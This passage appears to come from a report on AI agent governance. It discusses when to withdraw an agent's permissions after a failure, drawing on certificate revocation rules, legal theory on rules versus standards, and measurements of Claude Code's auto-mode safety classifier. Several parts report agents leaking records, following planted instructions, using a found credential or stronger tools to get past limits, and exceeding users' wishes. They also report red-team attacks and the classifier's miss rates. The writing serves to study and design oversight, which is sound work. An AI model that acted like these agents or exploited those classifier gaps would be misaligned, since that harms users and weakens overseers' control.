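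For the maintenance agent, a UCON-style policy might allow a session with the customer database while a fault report is open, an engineer is on duty and the agent has read fewer than 200 records. The number of records read is a changeable attribute, which rises as the agent uses its access. The policy could add an obligation, such as recording a reason every ten minutes. If the engineer closes the fault report, the agent reads its 200th record or no reason is recorded on time, the system ends the session, even though the agent passed every check at the start.

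In this design, a permission lasts only while its requirements hold, so the revocation condition is part of the grant. This removes the delay while somebody notices a problem and decides to act. The system still has to detect each change, so if it checks fault reports every five minutes, the agent may keep its access for up to five minutes after a report closes. And if the company writes "while the agent is diagnosing a fault" instead of "while the fault report is open", the system must assess the agent's purpose repeatedly instead of once.

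### How the rules for web certificates combine both designs

Certificate authorities have long had to follow written revocation conditions. These companies issue the credentials, called certificates, that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website, and they must sometimes revoke a certificate before it expires. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the technical standard known as RFC 5280, includes a procedure for software to check that a certificate is within its dates and has not been revoked.

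RFC 5280 provides ten codes for why a certificate was revoked, listed in the Wikipedia article *Certificate revocation list*. They include keyCompromise, for a private key that someone else may have obtained, and certificateHold, for a temporary suspension that the certificate authority can reverse. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, allows only six codes for web certificates in its *CA/Revocation Reasons*, and certificateHold is not among them. An authority that suspects a problem with a website's certificate therefore cannot suspend it temporarily instead of revoking it.

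The codes record a reason for revocation but don't specify when an authority should act. The Baseline Requirements of the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, do. As of mid-2025, the section *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate* listed 16 reasons. Five require revocation within 24 hours. For the other eleven, the authority should revoke within 24 hours and must do so within five days. The descriptions of these reasons vary, as the examples below show.

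| Reason for revoking | Kind of description | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The website's operator asks for it | A request, with no failure | 24 hours |
| Someone else has obtained the private key | A harmful result | 24 hours |
| A certificate covering many subdomains has authenticated a fraudulently misleading one | A listed act | 5 days |
| Someone has misused the certificate | A broad category | 5 days |
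| The operator has broken a material obligation in its contract | A broad category | 5 days |
| The key no longer meets technical standards, such as a minimum of 2,048 bits for one common type | A measured threshold | 5 days |
| The authority did not follow the Requirements when it issued the certificate | A broad category, covering someone else's failure | 5 days |

The general entry for misuse in the same list already covers the misleading subdomain, and both entries have the same deadline and code. The specific entry presumably helps by settling in advance that this act counts as misuse, while the general one covers frauds nobody has thought of yet. A company could write its rules for an agent the same way, listing a few acts that software can recognise and adding a broad category for people to judge.

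The deadlines depend on how urgent the problem is, not on how broadly it is described. A thief with the private key can impersonate the website immediately, whereas a certificate with a clerical error may be safe to use. The CA/Browser Forum's earlier rules required revocation within 24 hours for any of 15 problems. In *Ballot SC006* (2018), Wayne Thayer of Mozilla argued that, in cases where nobody was about to misuse the certificates, this could unduly harm operators who could not replace them in time. All 23 authorities and all five browser makers that voted accepted his proposal for two deadlines.

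The same ballot narrowed one of the descriptions. Authorities previously had to revoke a website's certificate if any information in it was "inaccurate or misleading". Thayer removed "or misleading" because it required a subjective judgment that could serve as an excuse for censorship. The dispute behind this began when a researcher legally registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, the name of a well-known payments company, and obtained a certificate for it. The certificate was accurate, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it was misleading. The Forum kept the broader wording for the certificates of subordinate authorities, which can issue certificates of their own.

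The ballot also improved the procedure for disputes. Within 24 hours of receiving a report about a certificate, the authority must investigate and send its preliminary findings to both the complainant and the website's operator. It then works with them to decide whether to revoke the certificate and, if so, on what date within the deadline. It should consider how serious the problem is, how revocation would affect the operator and visitors, how many reports it has received and who made them. A police report of illegal activity should count for more than a customer's complaint about a missing parcel. The operator can therefore present its side before the authority makes the final decision.

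Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, a certificate authority must revoke every certificate that uses a private key if it learns that an unauthorised person has obtained the key. The authority revokes all the certificates that share the flaw, just as a company would have to withdraw permissions from all its agents that run the same faulty model.

These rules have not always worked. Before Mozilla adopted a policy on reason codes, it found that some authorities gave no code or gave the same one every time. Even a correct code can be too general. Authorities use privilegeWithdrawn for both a fraudulent subdomain and a certificate with an inaccurate address, so the code alone does not distinguish fraud from carelessness. A company that wants to learn from its agents' failures should record which condition each failure met, not just a general label.

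Authorities also miss the deadlines. Wilson's *Revocation Timelines* (2024) describes many recent cases in which authorities revoked certificates after the five-day limit. Mozilla's *DigiCert* records an incident in which an authority delayed revocation while several major customers struggled to replace their certificates within 24 hours. A precise rule does little good if whoever must apply it cannot accept the consequences. Authorities must now keep a plan for mass revocations, with "specific, objective, and measurable thresholds" for activating it, and test it every year.

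The Forum is relying more on expiry. A website certificate issued before 15 March 2026 could last up to 398 days. The maximum is now 200 days, and it will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. The Requirements exempt some very short-lived certificates from the duty to revoke because they expire so soon.

### Permission that lapses with its evidence

A permission can also stop being justified before any expiry date, even if no one has done anything wrong. An owner usually trusts an agent because of some evidence, such as a test it passed, and the evidence may stop being relevant. Shajari proposes a system called assurance-conditioned continuous authorization (ACCA), which reduces an agent's permissions when this happens.

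The system starts with a ceiling, the most that the agent's owner is willing to let it do. Evidence then supports claims about the agent, and a policy specifies how much of the ceiling each set of claims justifies. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ),

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence is valid if, for example, it is authentic and up to date. It is applicable if the current state still meets the conditions under which it supports the claim. A test result can remain perfectly valid and cease to apply.

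Shajari's main example is an agent that trades in financial markets. Its owner has tested it in fairly calm conditions and allowed it to trade alone. Then prices begin to swing far more than they did in the test. The agent, its model and its credentials have not changed, and it has made no mistake, but the test is now weak evidence of how it will behave. ACCA can lower its trading limits, require human approval or allow it only to make recommendations. If the owner later obtains evidence that applies to turbulent markets, ACCA can expand the agent's permissions again, up to the ceiling.

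The system also has to stop actions that it approved before the agent's permissions changed but that haven't yet been carried out. Each time the permissions change, a counter called the authority epoch increases by one. Suppose an order is approved in epoch 41 and waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which begins epoch 42. The gateway to the broker rejects the order when it arrives because its approval belongs to epoch 41, and the agent must apply again under the new limit. Nobody edited the policy, so a system that revoked approvals only after a policy change could have let the order through.

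Sometimes only one approval should lapse. An agent may have permission to place orders of up to $10,000, and one $8,000 order may also need clearance from the compliance department. If the department withdraws the clearance, the order should fail, but the agent should keep its general permission. Shajari proposes a second counter for such cases, though the prototype does not include it.

ACCA extends UCON, as Shajari acknowledges. UCON continually checks whether a particular use may continue, whereas ACCA recalculates how much an agent may do at all. Unlike both of the company's rules for the leak, ACCA can withdraw permissions without a failure. If the maintenance agent had passed its privacy test on shoppers' records and the company then took on a hospital as a client, the agent could lose access to the hospital's records until someone tested it on medical data. A leak would count as new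 evidence against the claim that the agent chooses recipients correctly, and the agent would lose the permissions that depended on that claim. It might lose outside email, for example, but still be able to read code.

The evidence for ACCA is limited so far. Shajari tested one prototype in simulated trading, where it reduced and restored permissions as intended, ignored irrelevant changes and rejected outdated orders at a local gateway. This shows the mechanism can work in one setting, but Shajari does not claim that it prevents harmful behaviour in general. Somebody must also state in advance which permissions depend on which evidence, and when that evidence applies, so the system may not respond to a change that nobody thought to include. Shajari adds that writing down a requirement guarantees nothing if the system cannot reliably observe or enforce it. This limitation would apply to many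 rules about an agent's purpose.

Revocation conditions can also be too broad or too narrow because of how widely the company applies its test evidence. If it treats the privacy test result as valid only for the exact version of the database software in use that day, the agent will lose access at every routine update. If it treats the result as valid for all customer data, the agent will keep its access when the hospital's records arrive.

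## Choosing how broad the withdrawal should be

When the company tried its two draft rules on three new events, each rule produced at least one result the company would not have wanted. Better wording could fix those results, but the rules would still mishandle other events. Anyone who writes a revocation condition has to describe a class of failures before seeing them and choose one response for all of them.

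### Why rules written in advance misfire

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) describes rules as generalisations with a justification behind them. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for instance, is meant to ensure that only responsible people drive. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive. Even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may turn out badly in circumstances its writers didn't foresee.

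When following a rule's wording would defeat its purpose, an official can treat the rule as a rule of thumb and depart from it, which Schauer calls particularistic decision-making, or follow the wording anyway. Schauer sees a continuum between these approaches. For example, an engineer might decide each case afresh but take into account the value of having a predictable rule.

Schauer also argues that large categories are more likely than small ones to err in both directions. This can explain why the misuse trigger is the one more likely to miss harm, even though it covers a tiny class of events. A company whose only rule is that trigger has sorted the agent's conduct into two categories, emailing customer records to an outside address and everything else, where the agent keeps all its permissions. The second category is enormous and contains all the missed disclosures.

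The company must also decide who may depart from the wording. Schauer gives the example of a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Someone who admits a well-behaved guide dog seems to assert less authority than someone who uses the same rule to keep out bears and pigs. He cautions that this depends on which official errors one thinks are worse. With an AI agent, the company may well prefer the opposite, making it easier to extend the rule than to excuse a breach of it. The engineer on duty could suspend a permission after a leak that the rule doesn't mention, but would need a colleague's agreement to excuse a leak that the rule does mention. The company can reverse a mistaken suspension if the agent's users complain, but it can't recall leaked records.

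### When to decide case by case

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle most of the answer in advance, from standards, which leave most of it to whoever judges the case. A police officer who may fine anyone driving faster than 55 miles per hour is applying a rule, while one told only to "ensure safe driving" is applying a standard.

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) compares the two using the US requirement that airline pilots retire at 60. Diver supposes that the regulator wants pilots to stop flying when the risk of accidents, multiplied by their consequences, exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. The regulator could name an age, forbid anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk" from flying, or publish tables that combine factors such as age, experience, eyesight and blood pressure. The company could word its condition for the maintenance agent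 in the same three ways.

| Wording | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that emails customer records outside the company loses outside email | Everyone knows what it means | It leaves deployment in place even if the same flaw affects deployment |
| An agent loses any permission whose continued use poses an unreasonable risk | It is close to what the company wants | Engineers will disagree about what is unreasonable |
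| A table sets the response from the sensitivity of the data, the number of recipients, the agent's record and the tools it holds | It is objective and may separate dangerous failures from harmless ones | It takes a long time to write and is awkward to use in an emergency |

Diver doubts that any wording avoids these trade-offs. If the regulator lets especially healthy pilots continue past 60, it has to define "especially healthy", which raises the same difficulties. People can also misapply a vague standard, making it too broad or too narrow in practice. A more precise rule may therefore replace these mistakes with mistakes in how the rule is drafted.

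Diver compares wordings by their effects on compliance, their over- and under-inclusiveness, and the work of writing and applying them. He bases this classification loosely on Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) emphasises when this work is done. Rules typically take more work to create, and standards take more work to interpret and apply, which favours rules for frequent events. If a precise condition takes 40 hours to write and software then applies it automatically, while an engineer needs two hours to apply a standard to each failure, the rule saves time after 20 failures. The company would probably do better to let an engineer judge a kind of failure that may happen once in five years.

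Kaplow separates this choice from how simple or complex the law should be. That distinction is useful here because a category trigger is easily mistaken for a standard. "Any message containing company data to any outside address" is a very broad trigger, but it is still a rule that software could apply. The company can therefore decide how broad to make a trigger separately from how much discretion to allow.

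Two of Diver's observations suggest where discretion belongs. He notes that rules about licences tend to be less precise than prohibitions, since their main purpose is to predict future conduct, not to deter it. Revoking an agent's permission is similar. The agent probably won't behave better for fear of losing its email access, so precise wording would deter less, although it may still influence the agent's owner. Diver also finds that rules defining an offence tend to be more precise than rules fixing the punishment, because many people must interpret the definition, while a few officials decide penalties in far fewer cases. By the same reasoning, the company should write a precise trigger, which software must test against every message, and allow more judgment about the scope of the withdrawal, which matters only after a failure.

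### A test for each permission

Whoever exercises that judgment needs a test. Diver's aim for pilots, applied to each permission separately, provides one. The company should withdraw permission j if

qⱼ × Hⱼ > Vⱼ,

where qⱼ is the chance that the agent will use the permission harmfully before engineers repair the fault, Hⱼ is the harm that would result, and Vⱼ is the value of letting the agent keep the permission during that time.

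Vⱼ is easy to overestimate. Diver measures the benefit of keeping a pilot by the cost of a replacement, not by the value of the flights. If an engineer can deploy the agent's repairs for an extra $500 a week, the agent's permission to deploy is worth about $500 a week, however valuable the repairs are. Hⱼ is easy to underestimate, because customers bear much of the harm when their records leak. Diver includes costs to society as a whole and names the gap between private and social preferences as one likely cause of badly written regulations.

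The test also gives a measure of each kind of mistake. If the company withdraws a permission that was worth keeping, it loses the difference between the permission's value and the harm it would probably have done. If it keeps a permission it should have withdrawn, it loses the difference in the other direction. So

cost of overbreadth = Σ (Vⱼ − qⱼHⱼ), summed over permissions the company withdrew although Vⱼ > qⱼHⱼ;

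cost of underinclusion = Σ (qⱼHⱼ − Vⱼ), summed over permissions the company kept although qⱼHⱼ > Vⱼ.

The company can add these up over many failures to compare one revocation condition with another.

The test treats a 10% chance of losing $50,000 as equal to a 0.1% chance of losing $5 million, since both have an expected cost of $5,000. A small company that the larger loss would bankrupt should not treat them as equal. It should withdraw permissions that could cause such a loss even when the test's result is to keep them.

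### Shared and local causes

The hardest quantity to estimate is qⱼ. It depends mainly on whether the cause of the leak is shared, meaning it could also make the agent misuse its other permissions, or local, meaning it affects only the permission that failed. Whether the cause affects one copy of the agent or many is a separate question.

| Cause of the leak | Other permissions at risk? | Other copies at risk? |
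|---|---|---|
| A faulty setting in one copy's mail tool | No | No |
| A wrong entry in an address book that every copy uses | No | Yes |
| Corrupted memory in one running copy | Yes | No, unless copies share the memory |
| A model that follows planted instructions | Yes | Yes |

The first column of answers helps determine which permissions to withdraw, and the second helps determine which copies should lose them. The faulty address book would justify withdrawing only outside email, but from every copy. The corrupted memory would justify withdrawing several permissions from one copy.

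A problem that begins in one agent can also spread to others. *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, a 2026 paper on agents with long-term memory, reports 62 runs in which an agent retrieved from its memory a policy that was no longer in force, made an unsafe decision because of it, and recorded that decision in a journal. A second agent, asked an ordinary question about operations, repeated the decision in 42 of the 62 runs (67.7%), although it had never retrieved the old policy itself. When the experimenters filtered what the second agent could read, the number fell to 13 (21%). These agents worked in a test environment, but the experiment shows why engineers should check what agents share before concluding that the cause of a problem is confined to one of them.

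Right after a failure, the engineers usually don't know the cause. If s is the probability that it is shared, then

qⱼ = s × (chance of misuse if shared) + (1 − s) × (chance of misuse if local).

### A worked example

The figures here are invented. The maintenance agent leaked records by email and has lost access to outside email. The company is deciding whether to also remove its access to the customer database, worth $1,000 a week, and its ability to deploy code, worth $5,000 a week. If the cause is shared, there is a 20% chance each week that the agent will misuse either one. If the cause is local, the chance is 0.1%. Any misuse would cost $50,000.

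Suppose the engineers think there is a 30% chance that the cause is shared. The weekly chance of misuse for each permission is then

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0607,

and the expected harm is 0.0607 × $50,000 = $3,035 a week. This is more than the database access is worth and less than deployment is worth, so the agent should lose the database and keep deployment. If the engineers put the chance of a shared cause at only 5%, the expected harm falls to about $548 a week and the agent should keep both.

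The company can work out the break-even points beforehand. With these figures, it should withdraw database access once the probability of a shared cause passes about 9.5%, and deployment access once that probability passes about 50%. An engineer woken at night then only has to judge whether the probability is above or below each threshold.

The next table compares three fixed policies on ten such failures, three with a shared cause and seven with a local one. Each repair takes a week, and a choice counts as an error only if it proved wrong once the engineers knew the cause.

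| Policy after every leak | Cost of overbreadth | Cost of underinclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw neither | $0 | $42,000 | $42,000 |
| Withdraw the database only | $6,650 | $15,000 | $21,650 |
| Withdraw both | $41,300 | $0 | $41,300 |

Withdrawing both permissions every time is barely better than doing nothing. It prevents a great deal of harm in the three serious cases, but the company loses work in the other seven.

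The result depends heavily on the guesses. If a shared flaw led to misuse in 5% of weeks instead of 20%, the expected harm at a 30% probability would be $785 a week and the agent should keep both permissions. If misuse cost $100,000, the agent should lose both. There is also little reason to think that misusing the database and deploying bad code would cost the same. The calculation is most useful for showing the engineers which estimate the decision depends on, so they know what to investigate first.

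### Arguments for withdrawing more

Copies of one model have the same flaws, as people who favour broad withdrawal often point out. If a planted instruction works on one copy of the maintenance agent, it will probably work on the rest, and an attacker could use it on all of them in the same afternoon. This is a good reason to act on every copy, but a weaker reason to withdraw many permissions from each. Every copy could lose outside email and keep the ability to read code. Engineers can sometimes also treat the shared source of the problem directly. In the memory experiment, filtering what the second agent read prevented most of the repeated decisions without taking any tool from either agent.

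An agent that loses one tool may achieve the same result with another. Yang and colleagues found that agents often turned to more powerful tools when ordinary ones failed, and the PocketOS agent used a credential it had found in an unrelated file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as everything one mistake or compromise can reach before someone has to make a new authorisation decision. A warning in the agent's instructions does not reduce the blast radius.

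The memory experiment supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. A guardrail on the agent's tools made no statistically detectable difference compared with no defence, while two controls that acted before the agent read anything reduced the unsafe behaviour to its normal level. But agents rarely improvised. In one scenario, they went beyond what they should have done by writing their own short programs in 2 of 90 undefended trials and 4 of 90 trials with the guardrail. These numbers are too small to show that the guardrail caused this.

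The company can't always test permissions one at a time, because an agent that loses one permission may use another to do the same harm. In the worked example, at a 30% probability, withdrawing database access removes $3,035 of expected harm a week. If the agent would instead get the same records by deploying code that reads them, some of that harm moves to deployment. Once more than about 65% of it moves, withdrawing both permissions costs less than withdrawing database access alone. The company should therefore group permissions that can produce the same harm and test each group as a whole. This is a reason to withdraw close substitutes, but not to withdraw the permission to read code unless the code contains passwords.

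Delegation creates a similar problem. *VERA* requires a system that carries out several revocations at once to work out their joint effect, which may differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, a helper that has authority from both the maintenance agent and the billing agent stays active if only one agent withdraws it, but stops if both do. Someone who estimated the effect of each withdrawal separately would miss the loss of the helper.

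Finally, broad withdrawal is quick. An engineer who doesn't know the cause can stop everything immediately, whereas a narrow response requires a diagnosis while the agent continues to act. This argument is strong in the first hour but much weaker by the second week. A company that has prepared properly can also switch off outside email as fast as it can switch off everything, so it needs to switch off everything only if it suspects that something besides email is dangerous.

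### Arguments for withdrawing less

Broad withdrawal loses work, which the test already counts as Vⱼ, but it may also leave the agent with too few permissions to do its remaining work well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* relays an account of a year of agent deployments inside an organisation, where overly narrow permissions left agents making decisions with incomplete information. If the maintenance agent loses access to the database but can still deploy, it may release repairs without seeing the records they affect, so withdrawing database access would make its deployment permission more dangerous.

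The same source recommends that owners design read and write access separately, make ordinary access read-only, and have a person or a separate policy check approve each change. This works well for an agent that might break something, but less well for one that leaks, because an agent has to read records before it can leak them. Removing names and addresses from the database's results would help more against leaks.

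Severe rules may also go unused. If a department loses its agent for a week whenever a leak is reported, its staff have a reason to call the next leak a formatting error. Managers may also hesitate to apply the rule. Certificate authorities missed their revocation deadlines when customers could not replace certificates in time, and California's regulators were reluctant to use an all-or-nothing penalty against driverless-car companies. In the worked example, if the cause is certainly shared, withdrawing both permissions saves $14,000 a week and withdrawing only the database permission saves $9,000. But if managers would apply the broad rule less than about 64% as often as the narrow one, the narrow rule prevents more harm overall.

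A company can reduce this problem by relying on logs instead of confessions, and by treating concealment more severely than the leak. Logs don't help much with failures that only a person would recognise, such as a message to a colleague who had no reason to see it. Managers' reluctance to enforce the withdrawal is harder to fix, because when they think it will do more harm than good in a particular case, they are often right.

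People who lose an agent may also turn to something worse. Microsoft has warned of one such workaround, in which teams build agents on generic application identities. An employee might also paste the same customer records into a personal chatbot account, which the company can't see. The company should subtract the expected harm of the replacement when it estimates the benefit of a withdrawal. If removing access to the database avoids $3,035 of expected harm a week but pushes staff towards a workaround that adds $2,500, the real saving is $535, less than the $1,000 the access was worth.

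However, if the company always accepted this objection, staff could keep any dangerous tool by threatening to use a more dangerous one. The company can block the most likely workarounds or offer a supervised substitute, such as an engineer who runs database queries on request. If staff would turn to unsupervised tools even after a short interruption, the company has a problem that it cannot solve by choosing a different revocation condition.

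### Suspending broadly, then narrowing

Much of the argument for a broad withdrawal applies before anyone knows the cause, while most of the argument for a narrow one applies to lasting withdrawals. The company could therefore suspend a broad group of permissions immediately, investigate, and restore those the cause does not affect. The initial group should include the permissions that could produce the same kind of harm. After the leak, those are the permissions for email, the database and deployment, since all three can expose customer records.

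Suppose engineers investigate by giving fresh copies of the agent the same documents and task and checking whether they make similar mistakes with other tools. Assume this test detects a shared cause 80% of the time and wrongly indicates one 10% of the time. (The company would have to measure the error rates of a real test.) If the test finds no shared cause, the probability of one falls from 30% to about 9%, just under the break-even point for the database, so the agent gets both permissions back. If the test indicates a shared cause, the probability rises to about 77%, so the agent gets neither. Over the ten failures in the example, acting on this test would reduce the cost of errors from $21,650, under the best fixed policy, to $12,530.

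The suspension may not need to be broad while the test runs. At a 30% probability, a day without deployment costs about $714 in lost work and avoids about $434 of expected harm, so the company would do better to suspend only database access and leave deployment on during the investigation. The example therefore supports diagnosing and then adjusting, but does not by itself support suspending everything first.

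Some plausible changes to the figures would justify a one-day pause. It may cost much less than a seventh of a week's work, because most releases can wait a day. The danger may also be greatest just after the failure, especially if an attacker is still sending instructions. If a third of the week's expected harm fell on the first day, suspending deployment for that day would avoid about $1,012 of harm, well above the $714 cost. For an agent that approves hospital admissions or balances an electricity grid, even a brief pause could do more damage than the suspected flaw, so the company should start with a narrower restriction.

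*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes governing agents through private contracts, recommends narrowing what an agent may do when ending its authority altogether would cause significant loss. The parties agree on remedies and notice periods before any failure occurs. This spares them from bargaining during an emergency, though they have to guess which permissions will matter. The paper also cites NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. This may help against such an agent, but it would probably not have stopped the maintenance agent, which had permission to send email and never left its boundary.

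A temporary suspension can easily become permanent. Once the agent has stopped, the danger seems to be over, and the engineers who should diagnose the fault have other work to do. Staff find substitutes for the agent, and after a month nobody is sure who has the authority to lift the suspension. Mozilla's ban on putting website certificates on hold at least avoids that problem.

The company should instead set a deadline, perhaps 24 hours, and name the engineer who must make the next decision. If there is still no diagnosis by then, the engineer can apply the test with the best estimate available. Restoring everything would ignore the remaining risk, and automatically extending the whole suspension would give nobody a reason to finish the investigation. If the estimate is still 30%, the agent gets deployment access back and the database stays closed to it while the investigation continues.

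## Testing a condition for false alarms and misses

A company that withdraws permissions when a check detects a failure needs to know how often the check is wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the check blocks, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. The company needs both rates to judge the check, because a check that blocked every action would have a miss rate of zero but a false alarm rate of 100%.

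Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is a useful example because both Anthropic and outside researchers have measured it. It launched on 24 March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), and by November interactive sessions on every plan started in it by default.

Auto mode replaces a human check in which users had come to approve requests out of habit, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual commands. Some users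 had stopped reviewing commands altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts.

### How auto mode reviews an action

In its March post, Anthropic describes three ways of handling an agent's actions. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, are on a fixed allowlist and run immediately. Edits to files in the project folder also run immediately, because users can normally inspect and undo them with version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether to block the action.

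The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the results because planted instructions usually arrive through them. Without this material, the classifier may be unable to trace a detail to its source. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

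### Which rules name acts and which name categories

In March the classifier had more than twenty default block rules, which Anthropic sorted into four groups. Each group contains narrow descriptions of acts and broader descriptions of harm.

| Group | A rule that names an act | A rule that names a category |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Overwriting a project's shared history (a "force push") | Sending internal data outside |
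| Degrade security | Disabling logging | Installing anything that keeps access open for later |
| Cross trust boundaries | Running code copied from an outside repository | Sending data to a service the user never specified |
| Bypass review or affect others | Publishing changes straight to the main branch | Modifying shared resources the agent did not create |

The classifier processes all these rules as ordinary prose, so even a rule that names an act depends on how a model interprets it. Administrators who want a firmer block can write a separate deny rule, which software matches against the command before the classifier runs. Nothing the user types in the conversation can override a deny rule.

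The list has since grown to about 45 entries, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation as of November 2026. Many of the additions name specific acts, such as merging a code change that no human has approved. The list also has a catch-all category for deletions. If no more specific rule applies, the agent may not delete a resource that holds data unless it created the resource in that session or the user named it. The certificate rules also combine specific entries with a general one.

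One revision replaced a ban on a specific act with a ban on a category of changes. Early versions blocked every direct push to the main branch, meaning any change published straight to it. According to documentation Anthropic published in September, later versions allow these pushes but check their contents, and on any branch they block a change that would send secrets outside the repository when it runs. The old rule presumably stopped many harmless updates, and the new one covers a danger that depends little on which branch the agent uses.

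Anthropic's configuration guide sets the order in which rules and exceptions apply. Absolute prohibitions come first, and neither a listed exception nor the user's consent can lift them. The only built-in one forbids data exfiltration, which means sending private data outside the owner's trusted systems. Ordinary block rules come next. A listed exception can lift them, such as the one for installing software the project already declares, and so can a user who asks for the exact action. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push; the user has to ask for it specifically, as in "force-push this branch".

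If the maintenance agent ran under these rules, the absolute prohibition would presumably cover emailing customer records to a stranger. Deploying to production would fall under an ordinary block, which an engineer could clear by asking for that deployment.

### Denying one action and withdrawing autonomy

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent keeps all its tools. It is told why the action was denied and instructed to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. A false alarm therefore usually means the agent has to retry once.

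If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. The agent keeps its tools and credentials but loses permission to use them unsupervised. This is a category trigger, since denials for any reason count towards it. Its scope is broad, because the user must now approve every action that auto mode would have evaluated, but it affects only one session. The withdrawal can be very short, because auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the pending action.

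Users can't change either limit. The count towards 20 lasts for the whole session and resets only when it reaches the limit. The September documentation stated that any allowed action resets the count towards three. The November version omits that sentence, although "3 times in a row" implies something similar.

The rule for unattended runs has changed more. In March, Anthropic explained that Claude Code would end such a run when it reached either limit, because there was nobody to ask. According to the current documentation, the blocked action still does not run but the agent keeps working, so the limits no longer withdraw anything from an unattended agent.

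### What Anthropic measured in March

Anthropic tested for false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. To measure misses, it used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of these, and the two stages together missed 17%. Adding the second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, it raised misses from 1.8% to 5.7%.

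Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 calls are harmful. The first stage alone would block about nine of them, along with 849 harmless calls, so only about 1% of its denials would be justified. The full check would block about eight harmful calls and 40 harmless ones, so about 17% of its denials would be justified. Even with the full check, a company that withdrew a permission after a single denial would usually be punishing an agent that had done nothing wrong.

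The 17% is also quite uncertain, because it comes from only 52 actions, nine of which were misses. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. To measure the rate to within five percentage points, Anthropic would need about 220 such actions. Collecting them is slow, because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice.

The figure may also be biased, because Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore omits harmful actions that nobody recognised, and a classifier might well find those harder to detect too.

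In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a user's request that Claude "clean up the PR" as consent to a force push. Anthropic reworded the classifier's instructions to try to fix this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Comparing the check with human reviewers

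In August, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

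The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own systems, so 13.6% may understate how careful people are at work. Anthropic also gave no false alarm rate for either side of this comparison, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. Still, these limitations seem unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

The results also show that the testers would have added little to the classifier. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so some commands evidently looked harmless to both. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

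Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. For example, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks every call when he works on live infrastructure.

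In other tests, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo retested it, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on attacks that Anthropic had seen probably overstate the improvement. On the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

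A second outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with planted instructions while auto mode was on, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the test gives little evidence of how much auto mode contributed.

### Why an independent test found far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests whose goal was clear but whose target or risk was often vague. The agent had to delete old branches, cancel stale jobs, restart faulty services or remove stored files, and similar items nearby were off limits. For each request, the researchers had a list of the items the agent was authorised to change.

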